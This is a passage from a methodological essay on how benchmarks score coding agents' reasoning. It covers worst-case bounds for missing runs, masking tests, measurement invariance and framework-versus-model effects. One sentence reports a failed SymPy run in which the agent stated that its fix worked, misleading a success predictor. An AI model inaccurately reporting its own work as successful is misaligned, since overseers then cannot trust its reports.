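Leaving out the incomplete runs still leaves the comparison unfair. It removes 21% of TraeAgent's runs, all of them failures, but only about 4% of each other agent's. TraeAgent's success rate among the remaining runs rises from 53% to 67%, while AutoCodeRover's rises from 29% to 30%. Successful runs have much higher file recall, so TraeAgent's average recall rises most. The agents are also no longer compared on the same tasks. Researchers could fix that by using only tasks on which all three agents' patches applied, and there must be at least 375 of these. But this set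 would still be skewed towards tasks on which TraeAgent didn't hang.

Dropping the runs gives the same averages as assuming that they resemble the agent's other runs. That assumption is somewhat plausible for TraeAgent, since many of its unusable patches came from runs that hung. But an agent is probably more likely to hang on a hard task that takes many steps. If the missing runs instead resemble the agent's failed runs with usable patches, AutoCodeRover averages 0.856 and TraeAgent 0.806, a gap of 0.050. The published data aren't enough to tell which assumption is better.

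### Worst-case bounds

Manski's alternative is to assume nothing about the missing values except their possible range. Recall lies between 0 and 1, so the average over all runs must satisfy

R · (1 − m) ≤ average ≤ R · (1 − m) + m,

where R is the average over complete runs and m is the share of incomplete ones. The lower bound gives every incomplete run a score of 0, and the upper bound gives it 1. The distance between them is m, which is why TraeAgent's bounds are so wide.

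| Bounds over all 528 runs | AutoCodeRover | TraeAgent | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| File recall | 0.825–0.863 | 0.671–0.882 | 0.861–0.903 |
| Step recall | 0.384–0.422 | 0.327–0.538 | 0.442–0.483 |
| File over-prediction | 0.066–0.104 | 0.319–0.529 | 0.045–0.087 |

No ranking on file recall is certain, because all three agents' ranges overlap. Mini-SWE-agent's lead over AutoCodeRover is nearly certain, since it would reverse only if AutoCodeRover had nearly perfect recall in its 20 incomplete runs and mini-SWE-agent had almost none in its 22. The order of AutoCodeRover and TraeAgent is much less certain.

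Two other results hold even in the worst case. Mini-SWE-agent has higher step recall than AutoCodeRover, and TraeAgent lists a larger share of irrelevant files than either of the other agents. The second result doesn't depend on why TraeAgent's patches failed to apply.

The bounds on file recall narrow under the modest assumption that the summariser didn't credit any files by mistake. A usable patch can add files to an agent's account, and extra files can't lower recall, so the published score of an incomplete run is the lowest it could have received with a usable patch. The lower bounds then rise to the published averages, which are 0.840 for AutoCodeRover, 0.746 for TraeAgent and 0.890 for Mini-SWE-agent. Mini-SWE-agent now ranks first, since the other agents' upper bounds are 0.863 and 0.882. AutoCodeRover and TraeAgent still can't be ranked against each other. If AutoCodeRover kept its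 published average, TraeAgent would need a recall of about 0.80 in its incomplete runs to catch up, which is between the averages for its complete runs that failed (0.64) and those that succeeded (0.955).

Stronger assumptions give sharper conclusions that are harder to believe, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. Others have found assumption-free bounds too wide to be useful. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran tried such worst-case bounds for surveys with missing answers but abandoned them because they were often very conservative.

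*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) explains that such bounds narrow only with better data, such as data with fewer missing values, so running more tasks wouldn't help. Fixing the tool sessions that hang would narrow TraeAgent's bounds more than doubling the benchmark would. The bounds also don't account for chance variation between runs or for possible errors in the scores of complete runs, even though those scores depend heavily on the patch.

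When a provider hides all of an agent's reasoning, m is 1. The bounds on a score for written reasoning are then 0 and 1, so any score is possible.

### What each remedy assumes

| Remedy | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Use only what every agent exposes | The shared part represents each agent's reasoning equally well |
| Use each agent's fullest record | The amount of visible text doesn't affect the score |
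| Fill gaps from the patch | The patch reflects each agent's reasoning equally well |
| Score written and inferred reasoning separately | Written reasoning is comparable among agents with the same exposure |

Comparing agents only on what all of them expose is the simplest approach, but if one agent has no reasoning text, the whole comparison is limited to actions and patches. Using each agent's fullest record keeps the most information, but it assumes that differences between the records don't affect the scores, which is usually false. For example, it gave three identical `tablekit` agents recall scores of 3/3, 1/3 and 0/3.

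Filling gaps in the recorded reasoning from the patch, as RACE-Bench does, provides something to score for every agent, but an agent can reach the same patch by planning or by trial and error. It also makes agents with little written reasoning look more like those with a lot, because most of both accounts comes from the patch.

Researchers could avoid this mixing by giving each agent one score based only on what it wrote and another based only on what the patch implies. An agent without reasoning text would get no score for written reasoning, rather than a zero. Researchers could then compare the written scores of agents that expose their reasoning to the same extent, and compare the patch scores of all the agents.

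For example, Liu, Kim and colleagues compared the functions and methods an agent named before patching with those its final patch changed, on 107 Python tasks. The table shows recall against the gold patch for three frameworks, all using MiniMax-M3.

| Recall of functions and methods | Named before patching | Changed in the patch |
|---|---|---|
| DeskCheck | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| SWE-Doctor | 0.18 | 0.63 |
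| mini-SWE-agent | no separate output | 0.46 |

From the patches alone, DeskCheck and SWE-Doctor look almost equally good at finding the right code, but SWE-Doctor named far less of it beforehand. This gap may not reflect poor reasoning, because the first column counts only the locations in SWE-Doctor's diagnosis records. SWE-Doctor passes those records to mini-SWE-agent to write the patch, and mini-SWE-agent may work out more locations at that stage. A combined score would hide this difference between the frameworks and make it harder to explain.

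Mini-SWE-agent has no score in the first column because it has no separate stage for naming locations. A zero there would have made it look worse than SWE-Doctor for something unrelated to its reasoning.

The drawback of separate scores is that they don't produce a single ranking. An agent could lead on its patches and trail on its written reasoning, and a hosted agent might appear in only one of the two comparisons.

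### A masking test

Researchers can measure how much a score depends on exposure by hiding reasoning that they already have. A masking test would start with runs of an open-weight model whose full text is available:

1. Copy each record and cut the copies down to poorer formats. One copy might keep only the thoughts that the framework requested, another a one-sentence summary of each step, and a third only the actions.
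2. Score every version with the same summariser, judge and prompts, and without adding anything from the patch.
3. For each format f, calculate the average change in score over the n runs:

Δ_f = (1/n) Σᵢ [S(full record of run i) − S(record of run i in format f)].

4. Calculate this separately for each module, and for successful and failed runs.

In the `tablekit` example, cutting the full text to the summary lowers recall by 2/3 and over-prediction by 1/4. Scoring the full records twice would show how much of such a change comes from variation in the judge's answers.

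The first round of scoring must leave out the patch because it would restore much of the information the test had removed. Adding the patch in a second round would show how much recall improves when the missing reasoning is inferred from it. If recall returned to its original level, the patch would be a good substitute for the missing text, at least for that module and that score.

Suppose an open-weight agent seems to reason better than a hosted agent because its step recall is 0.45 with full text, while the hosted agent's is 0.35 with summaries. If the open-weight agent's recall falls to 0.30 when its text is cut down to similar summaries, the hosted agent has the higher recall when both are compared using summaries. This assumes that the researchers' summaries resemble the provider's, so it would be worth trying several summarising models.

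It is safer to cut the fuller record down than to raise the hosted agent's score by the measured 0.15. Raising it assumes that the hosted agent's summaries omit as much as the open-weight agent's do. Li tested a similar kind of correction on judges that decide whether a patch works. It takes the judge's error rates on one version of an agent and uses them to correct the success rate of the next:

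corrected rate = (share of new patches accepted − F) / J,

where F is the share of faulty patches that the judge accepted from the old version, and J is the share of working patches it accepted minus F. If the judge's error rates change between versions and shift the accepted share by δ, the corrected rate is wrong by δ/J. Since J is normally less than 1, the correction magnifies the error. With J at 0.5, a shift of three percentage points becomes an error of six. On SWE-bench, Li found that this correction increased the error in comparisons between versions from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

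### Judging the same runs with more or less text

Several published experiments have changed how much of a run a judge can see, though none used scores like those in RACE-Bench. *R2E-Gym* (2025) describes models trained to predict whether a coding run succeeded. A model given the patch and the full trajectory was right 71.8% of the time, compared with 68.0% for one given only the patch. Choosing among 26 attempts at each task, the first picked a working patch on 42.8% of tasks and the second on 37.6%. A third model, apparently trained on trajectories without the agent's thoughts, was right 68.8% of the time and picked a working patch on 41.4% of tasks. If it was trained that way, most of the trajectory's benefit in choosing patches came from the actions and their results, not from the thoughts.

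The agent's thoughts could also mislead the predictor. In one failed run on the SymPy project, the predictor gave the most weight to the agent's own statements that the fix worked, and it wrongly predicted success. The researchers trained a separate predictor for each kind of input, so these results show how useful the text is, but not how a single judge's scores would change without it.

Li had the same three judges assess patches from 21 configurations on 100 tasks, with and without the agent's final message. Li expected the message to make judges accept more faulty patches, but found no such increase. So a confident closing message may do less harm than the SymPy example suggests. The result doesn't show that hiding reasoning is harmless in RACE-Bench, where the judge looks for particular files and steps. If one of those items appears only in the hidden text, removing that text lowers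 recall even if the judge's assessment of the patch stays the same.

The position of the missing text can matter too. In *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked a judge which step was responsible for the outcome of a run, using tasks where the agent had to find the right files. They changed only whether the judge could see later steps. When it could, it chose a later step in 59 of 70 runs, with an average shift of about half the length of the run. Two other judges showed the same shift on a smaller set. If a record stops when a run hangs, a judge could therefore choose a different step than it would with a complete record. A masking test should try removing the end of a record as well as removing text throughout.

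A masking test also needs a control, because a judge may give plausible scores without using the record. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) compared how often a judge flagged 300 faulty customer-support runs and the correct runs they came from, all simulated. Each faulty run was a correct run with one fault added, and some correct runs were used more than once. Four kinds of fault, such as issuing a refund without checking eligibility, left the final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with these faults, depending on the kind. It flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so it was not detecting the faults.

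The same model flagged every one of these faults and none of 100 correct runs when it saw all the steps and was told to check each one. When it saw the steps but was told to judge only the reply, its flag rate was 69 percentage points higher on faulty runs than on the matching correct ones, down from 100. The result therefore depended on the instructions as well as on what the model could see, so a masking test has to keep the prompts the same.

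For coding agents, the control could be a record from a different run of the same task. If an agent's score hardly changed when the judge read another agent's record instead, the score would depend mostly on the task. A large drop would be better evidence that the score measures something about the agent.

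## Whether the same category means the same thing in different agents

A category can mean different things in different agents, so even complete records don't guarantee a fair comparison. Suppose two `tablekit` agents each spend 20% of their actions running tests. One runs the tests after every edit to check its work. The other is stuck and keeps rerunning a failing test without changing any code. A parser labels both agents' actions correctly, but the same share of tests is a good sign in the first agent and a bad sign in the second.

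### Measurement invariance

Psychologists have a similar problem when they compare questionnaire answers from different groups. As Van De Schoot, Schmidt and colleagues explain in *Measurement Invariance* (2015), such comparisons require that the relation between people's answers and the trait behind them does not depend on the group. If X is an agent's score, η the quality of its reasoning and g the agent, the condition is

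Pr(X | η, g) = Pr(X | η).

In other words, two agents that reason equally well should have the same chance of getting any given score.

Van De Schoot and colleagues describe a study of soldiers who served in Afghanistan or Iraq. The researchers found it almost impossible to compare stress scores from before and after deployment, because the level of stress at which soldiers gave a particular answer had shifted.

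Invariance has several levels, and each level permits more comparisons than the one before it. The table takes the names of the levels from *Measuring Cross-Cultural Supernatural Beliefs with Self- and Peer-Reports*, a questionnaire study, and the last column applies them to RACE-Bench.

| Level | Requirement | What researchers can compare | Equivalent in RACE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | the same items belong to the same categories in every group | the overall structure | every agent's reasoning fits the five modules |
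| Metric | a change in quality also changes the score by the same amount | correlations | better planning raises each agent's step recall equally |
| Scalar | equal quality also gives equal scores | averages | agents that plan equally well get the same step recall |

Sorting every agent's reasoning into the same five modules achieves at most the configural level of measurement invariance, where agents share the same categories. Ranking agents by average recall requires the scalar level, where agents with the same underlying reasoning have the same expected score. The three `tablekit` agents violate the scalar level because their reasoning is identical but their recall is 3/3, 1/3 and 0/3.

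Strict invariance rarely holds even for questionnaires, so some researchers accept small differences in measurement between groups. For coding agents, the practical question is whether these differences are large enough to change a ranking.

Testing this directly would require an independent measure of reasoning quality, which these studies don't have. Ma and colleagues tested the related question of whether a behavior goes with success in the same way in each of their 126 configurations from 43 frameworks.

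### Measuring the effect in each configuration

Ma and colleagues treated each configuration like one study in a meta-analysis, a method for combining results from many studies. For numerical features, such as the share of turns that produce an error, they calculated

r = 1 − 2U / (n₁n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of resolved and failed runs. To find U, pair every resolved run with every failed run and count the pairs in which the resolved run has the higher value. An r of +1 means that every resolved run has a lower value than every failed one, and −1 means the reverse.

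For example, suppose a configuration's resolved runs have error rates of 5%, 10% and 20%, and its failed runs have 15% and 30%. Pairing each resolved run with each failed run gives six pairs, and the resolved run has the higher rate in only one of them (20% against 15%). So r = 1 − 2/6 = 0.67, which means resolved runs tend to have lower error rates in this configuration.

They then measured how much the effects differ between configurations:

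Q = Σ wₘ(rₘ − r̄)²

I² = max(0, 1 − (K − 1)/Q) × 100%

Here rₘ is the effect in configuration m, r̄ is the weighted average, and K is the number of configurations. The weight wₘ is 1 divided by the sampling variance of rₘ, so more precise estimates count more. I² is the share of the variation between configurations that is not due to sampling noise.

Suppose four configurations have effects of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, each with a standard error of 0.1. The average is 0.4 and every weight is 100, so Q = 100 × (0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.09) = 20 and I² = 1 − 3/20 = 85%. I² would also be 85% if the effects were −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, even though the behavior would then go with failure in two of the configurations rather than with success in all four. Ma and colleagues therefore also counted how many configurations had positive effects and how many had negative ones.

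### Which signals keep their direction

The table shows six of the 13 numerical features, measured in the 119 configurations that had enough resolved and failed runs. The counts leave out configurations with effects near zero.

| Feature | Average effect | Lower value goes with success | Higher value goes with success | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | +0.320 | 111 | 4 | 91.4% |
| Returning to an earlier pattern of actions | +0.263 | 113 | 3 | 90.3% |
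| Error rate | +0.006 | 47 | 48 | 69.4% |
| Share of exploration | +0.018 | 61 | 44 | 89.4% |
| Share of edits | +0.026 | 60 | 42 | 88.7% |
| Share of tests | −0.036 | 29 | 55 | 75.7% |

Shorter runs are associated with success in almost every configuration. A lower error rate is associated with success in 47 configurations and with failure in 48. Running a test after changing the code, which is often recommended, is associated with success in 50 configurations and with failure in 33.

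Ma and colleagues suggest that errors have different causes in different workflows. When an agent explores at length before editing, errors may mean that it has lost its way. When an agent edits and tests in quick cycles, errors may be a normal part of repairing the code. This explanation is plausible, but the study is observational and doesn't test it.

An even split is not enough to show that error rate has opposite meanings in different configurations, because chance would produce a roughly even split if error rate were unrelated to success in all of them. The I² of 69.4% is better evidence, because it means the effects vary about three times as much as noise would predict.

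The real effects are probably small, though, which would make error rate a weak signal in most configurations as well as an inconsistent one. If each configuration had 500 runs, half of them resolved, an I² of 69.4% would imply a typical effect of about 0.08 in either direction. A resolved run would then have a lower error rate than an unresolved one in 54% of pairs in one configuration and 46% in another.

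I² can also make small differences look important. In *Undue reliance on I2 in assessing heterogeneity may mislead* (2008), Rücker, Schwarzer and colleagues simulated larger versions of 70 heart attack trials, keeping the variation in true effects the same. I² rose from 18.6% to 96.0% when the trials were 64 times as large, because sampling noise had almost disappeared. Ma and colleagues have about 500 runs per configuration, so some of their high I² values reflect precise estimates. They call a feature "configuration-specific" if its I² is at least 75%, but *From Five‐Number Summary to Absolute Heterogeneity*, a review of meta-analysis methods, finds no theoretical justification for fixed cut-offs. Rücker and colleagues recommend reporting τ², the variance of the true effects, which does not grow with study size.

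Even when a signal is consistently related to success within configurations, its averages can't be used to compare different configurations. Shorter runs, for example, are more likely to succeed within a configuration. But when Ma and colleagues grouped configurations by the shape of their runs, one group had a median of 44 turns and another had a median of 10, and both resolved 42.1% of their tasks.

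### Is it the framework or the model?

To find out what explains the differences in effects, Ma and colleagues calculated

R² = 1 − τ²(after accounting for the label) / τ²(before),

once with the framework as the label and once with the model family. For the number of turns, the framework explains 64% of the variation between configurations and the model family 10%.

Framework explains more of the variation partly because it has more labels. With 43 labels for 119 configurations, many frameworks appear only a few times, so the regression can fit their results closely even if the framework has no effect. When Ma and colleagues shuffled the framework labels 2,000 times, the shuffled labels explained 33% of the variation on average and 45% at the 95th percentile.

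The 64% for the number of turns is well above this baseline, while the 35.5% for error rate is close to what random labels achieve. Seven of the 13 features passed the test: the number of turns, five measures of how agents order or repeat their actions, and the rate at which one error leads to another.

The framework did not pass the test for the other six measures. Two of these, the share of tests and the share of action patterns that follow an error, were linked to model family more strongly than expected by chance. Neither framework nor model family convincingly explained the differences in error rate, repeated commands, or the shares of exploration and edits. These effects still vary between configurations, but the reason is unclear from the data.

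The framework and model labels are also hard to separate in these data. Teams submit the pairings they think will do best, so 36 frameworks appear with only one model family. Ma and colleagues therefore also looked at three models that each ran in six to eight frameworks. The framework explained 78% of the variation in the ranking of runs on the median action feature with Claude 4 Sonnet, 56% with GPT-4o and 33% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

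*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) seems to contradict this. The paper covers 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the same 500 tasks and concludes that the model drives both behavior and success. Claude 4 Sonnet behaved similarly in SWE-agent and OpenHands, even though SWE-agent's instructions are about 350 characters long and OpenHands' are 5,602.

| Claude 4 Sonnet | SWE-agent | OpenHands |
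|---|---|---|
| Median steps | 56 | 60 |
| Checking actions per run | 18.2 | 20.0 |
| Resolved rate | 66.6% | 70.4% |

Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the studies measured. Mehtiyev and Assunção compared the total amount of checking, and they also found that SWE-agent wrote more scripts to reproduce the bug while OpenHands searched more. Ma and colleagues measured shares of particular actions, which would reflect that difference. Their test category covers runs of standard test tools, so it would probably miss scripts that reproduce a bug, which Mehtiyev and Assunção count as checking. Two agents could therefore do the same amount of checking but have very different shares of tests.

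The choice of frameworks matters too. SWE-agent and OpenHands both run the model in an open-ended loop, so they are probably more alike than eight frameworks chosen from the whole collection would be. Even in Mehtiyev and Assunção's data, a framework from EPAM resolved 76.8% of the tasks with Claude 4 Sonnet, 10.2 points more than SWE-agent.

The other main evidence is that agents with the same model tend to solve the same tasks. Agents with Claude 4 Sonnet in different frameworks had the same outcome on 85% to 88% of tasks, while agents with different models in SWE-agent had the same outcome on 47% to 85%. But agreement depends on how many tasks each agent solves. SWE-agent resolved 22.6% of tasks with GPT-4 and 66.6% with Claude 4 Sonnet, so the two could have the same outcome on at most 56% of tasks. SWE-agent and OpenHands, both with Claude 4 Sonnet, would agree on about 57% of tasks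 by chance. It would be fairer to compare pairs with similar resolved rates, or to use kappa, which corrects for chance agreement.

### The effect of a framework depends on the model

Asking whether the framework or the model matters more assumes that each has the same effect regardless of which one it is paired with. Zhao, Poskitt and Lo (2026) tested this assumption in *Pairing Matters* by running every combination of six frameworks and three small open-weight models on the same 100 tasks.

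| Tasks resolved out of 100 | SWE-agent | OpenHands | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Agentless | AutoCodeRover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 22 | 63 | 61 | 57 | 39 | 19 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 51 | 42 | 51 | 49 | 23 | 28 |
| Devstral-Small | 31 | 54 | 44 | 22 | 17 | 27 |

OpenHands resolves 41 more tasks than SWE-agent with Qwen3-Coder-Next and 23 more with Devstral-Small, but nine fewer with GLM-4.7-Flash. The loss of nine could be chance, because each combination attempted each task only once. But the 50-task difference between the gain with Qwen3-Coder-Next and the loss with GLM-4.7-Flash is much too large to be chance, so the effect of switching to OpenHands depends on the model.

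The reasons for failure also changed with the pairing of agent and model. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, 95% of SWE-agent's failures were runs that stalled, repeated themselves or exhausted their budget, compared with 32% of OpenHands' failures. SWE-agent's share was 35% with GLM-4.7-Flash and 25% with Devstral-Small. Two Claude models assigned these labels and agreed only moderately (κ = 0.60), but their disagreement is unlikely to explain differences this large.

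These models are weaker than the best current ones, so the results don't rule out Mehtiyev and Assunção's view that frameworks matter less as models improve. RACE-Bench's runs with GPT-5.2, a stronger model, still had a 40-point gap between frameworks.

Shu and colleagues found a similar dependence in how agents work. Their TraceProbe tool aligns a failed run with another configuration's successful run of the same task and rates how far the two diverge. The table shows how often the runs differed noticeably in the files they worked on and in the functions they changed.

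| Configurations compared | Held fixed | Different files | Different functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code and OpenCode | Opus 4.6 | 38.5% | 52.4% |
| Codex and OpenCode | GPT-5.4 | 95.0% | 42.6% |
| Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | OpenCode | 71.7% | 17.0% |
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5 | OpenCode | 39.7% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 | OpenCode | 79.2% | 19.2% |

Changing the framework produced both the largest and the smallest difference in files. The three highest figures all involve GPT-5.4 in OpenCode, so this pairing seems unusual, rather than OpenCode or GPT-5.4 in general. Changing the framework had a more consistent effect on functions, though the function percentages cover fewer comparisons because TraceProbe couldn't always identify the function.

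Some of TraceProbe's ratings depend on which successful run is used as the reference. When Shu and colleagues used a different one, the rating for files changed in fewer than 1% of comparisons, but the rating for unstable edits changed in 22%.

TraceProbe's results on SWE-bench Pro show how a label can misrepresent an agent. Claude Code and OpenCode, both with Opus 4.6, solved similar shares of the 266 tasks. TraceProbe flagged 49.6% of Claude Code's runs for making at least five edits without first using a planning tool, compared with 0.4% of OpenCode's. It flagged OpenCode more often for rereading files, in 43.6% of runs compared with 16.9%. The difference in planning flags doesn't establish that Claude Code plans far less, because an agent can plan in its reasoning without calling a planning tool.

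The meaning of a signal can also depend on the tasks. Failed runs were more likely than successful ones to repeat the same search within a few actions on SWE-bench Verified, but less likely to do so on SWE-bench Pro. Long stretches of searching and reading without an edit or a test were more common in failed runs on both benchmarks.

### Task difficulty can create a stable signal

Task difficulty could explain much of the link Ma and colleagues found between short runs and success, even though this looks like the safest of their findings. Suppose an agent attempts ten easy tasks in 20 steps each and solves nine, then attempts ten hard tasks in 60 steps each and solves three. Its successful runs average 30 steps and its failed runs 55, although successful and failed runs are equally long on tasks of the same difficulty.

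Mehtiyev and Assunção found that within each of the 19 agents, failed runs were 14% to 112% longer than successful ones. But when they compared different agents on the same task, successful runs were longer on 263 of 416 tasks (63%), with an average of 44.0 steps against 39.6.

Comparing one agent's runs on different tasks mixes the effect of run length with that of task difficulty. Comparing different agents on one task mixes it with the effect of ability, because better agents may work for longer. Ma and colleagues compared runs within each configuration, so their 111 to 4 split could partly reflect hard tasks taking longer for almost every agent. Separating the effect of length from those of difficulty and ability requires several runs of the same agent on the same task, some successful and some not.

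Mehtiyev and Assunção recommend looking at how agents use their steps instead. Agents that waited longer before their first edit resolved more tasks (a rank correlation of 0.68), as did those that spent more of their steps on checking (0.50). These correlations are based on only 19 agents, and stronger models may both wait longer and write better code for unrelated reasons. Trae with a Doubao model was an exception, resolving 78.5% of tasks while spending 0.1% of its steps on checking. Either it rarely needed to test its patches, or the classification rules missed its tests.

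### Agents with equal success can work differently

Badertdinov and Golubev looked at the opposite case, in which success is the same and behavior may differ. They found 60 pairs of configurations that used the same framework with different models and had resolved rates within one percentage point of each other on at least 50 shared tasks. They compared each pair on six measures:

- the number of actions
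- the share spent on exploration
- edits to files other than tests
- test runs
- repeated failures
- actions after the last useful step

All 60 pairs differed on at least two measures, and 58 differed on at least three.

Agents can act differently from run to run, so some differences could be due to chance. Badertdinov and Golubev checked this by comparing each configuration with itself. They took four of its five runs on each task, split them at random into two halves, and repeated the comparison with 100 different splits.

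| Measures that differ | Two halves of one configuration | Two configurations with similar success |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 30.5% | 100% |
| At least two | 6.4% | 100% |
| At least three | 0.8% | 96.7% |

A difference on only one measure is weak evidence, because six independent tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate, would produce at least one false alarm 26% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶), close to the observed 30.5%. Differences on three or more measures almost never happened by chance.

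Two agents with the same resolved rate may solve different tasks, which could account for some of the differences in their behavior. But large differences also appeared on tasks that both agents always solved. On one such task, from the PyPSA project, Claude Opus 5 averaged 62.4 actions and 12.4 test runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 15.0 and 3.4.

The reasoning effort setting can matter as much as the model. With medium effort, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 averaged 24.4 and 24.2 actions in the same framework. Raising GPT-5.5 to xHigh increased its average to 43.4. Comparing GPT-5.4 at medium effort with GPT-5.5 at xHigh could therefore make an effect of the setting look like a difference between the models.

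Effort doesn't affect every category equally. The next table shows Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code on 110 tasks.

| | Low effort | xHigh effort |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per run | 31.3 | 54.4 |
| Searches and reads per run | 14.4 | 27.1 |
| Test runs per run | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| Runs that review the changes after the last edit | 12.7% | 66.8% |

Over half the extra actions were searches and reads, while the small increase in test runs could be due to chance. Effort would appear to have little effect on how carefully an agent checks its work if a study measured this by test runs, but a large effect if it used reviews of the changes.

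### What to hold fixed, repeat and report

A comparison of models should use the same framework, tasks, tools, budget and effort setting. A comparison of frameworks should use the same model and effort setting. Because frameworks work better with some models than others, one pairing can't support a general claim about either. The simplest solution is to run every framework with every model, as Zhao and colleagues did, and report the framework's effect separately for each model. Researchers who can't change the model in a commercial tool can still compare that tool with others, but they should attribute the result to the whole configuration.

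Each agent should also attempt each task several times. Researchers can then split an agent's runs in half to measure how much its scores vary by chance. They can also compare the same agent's successful and failed runs on the same task, which removes differences in ability and difficulty. For RACE-Bench, five attempts at each of 100 tasks by each pairing of three frameworks and three models would require 4,500 runs, five times as many as in Liu and colleagues' three-by-three comparison.

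Averages across agents can hide opposite effects, so a study should report the effect in each configuration with its uncertainty, and count how many effects are positive and how many are negative. If it attributes the differences to frameworks or models, it should also report how much of those differences shuffled labels would explain. Researchers should choose their categories before they see the results, since an agent can look careful on one measure of checking and careless on another.

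### From actions to reasoning modules

These studies measured actions, resolved rates and types of failure, not reasoning modules, so they can't establish whether RACE-Bench's modules mean the same thing in every agent. But their results make it risky to assume so, because even an action such as a test run, which is easier to identify than a planning step, varies in its relation to success between configurations. Scores for reasoning also depend on how much text an agent exposes, the writing instructions in its framework, and how the summariser interprets the text.

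RACE-Bench's content modules may have an advantage over action counts because they measure whether the agent got something right. Finding the file that needs to change is useful in any framework, whereas running many tests can be good or bad. In the main experiment, file and step recall were higher in successful runs than in failed ones for all three agents. This consistency is encouraging, but three agents with one model are a small sample. Similarity to the gold patch and task difficulty could each produce the same pattern.

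Liu and colleagues could extend the test to the nine combinations of framework and model they ran on 100 tasks. Each has enough successful and failed runs to meet Ma and colleagues' minimum. After scoring the reasoning in all the runs, they could calculate r for each module in each combination and count how many values are positive and how many are negative. If high step recall correlated with success in some combinations and with failure in others, a ranking based on step recall would be hard to defend.

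Even nine effects in the same direction would not justify comparing averages, because a framework's prompt can raise recall in both successful and failed runs without improving the agent's plans. To check for this, researchers could use a variant of the masking test in which they rewrite one run's reasoning in the style of each framework and score every version. If the scores differed, part of the gap between agents would come from how their frameworks record reasoning.
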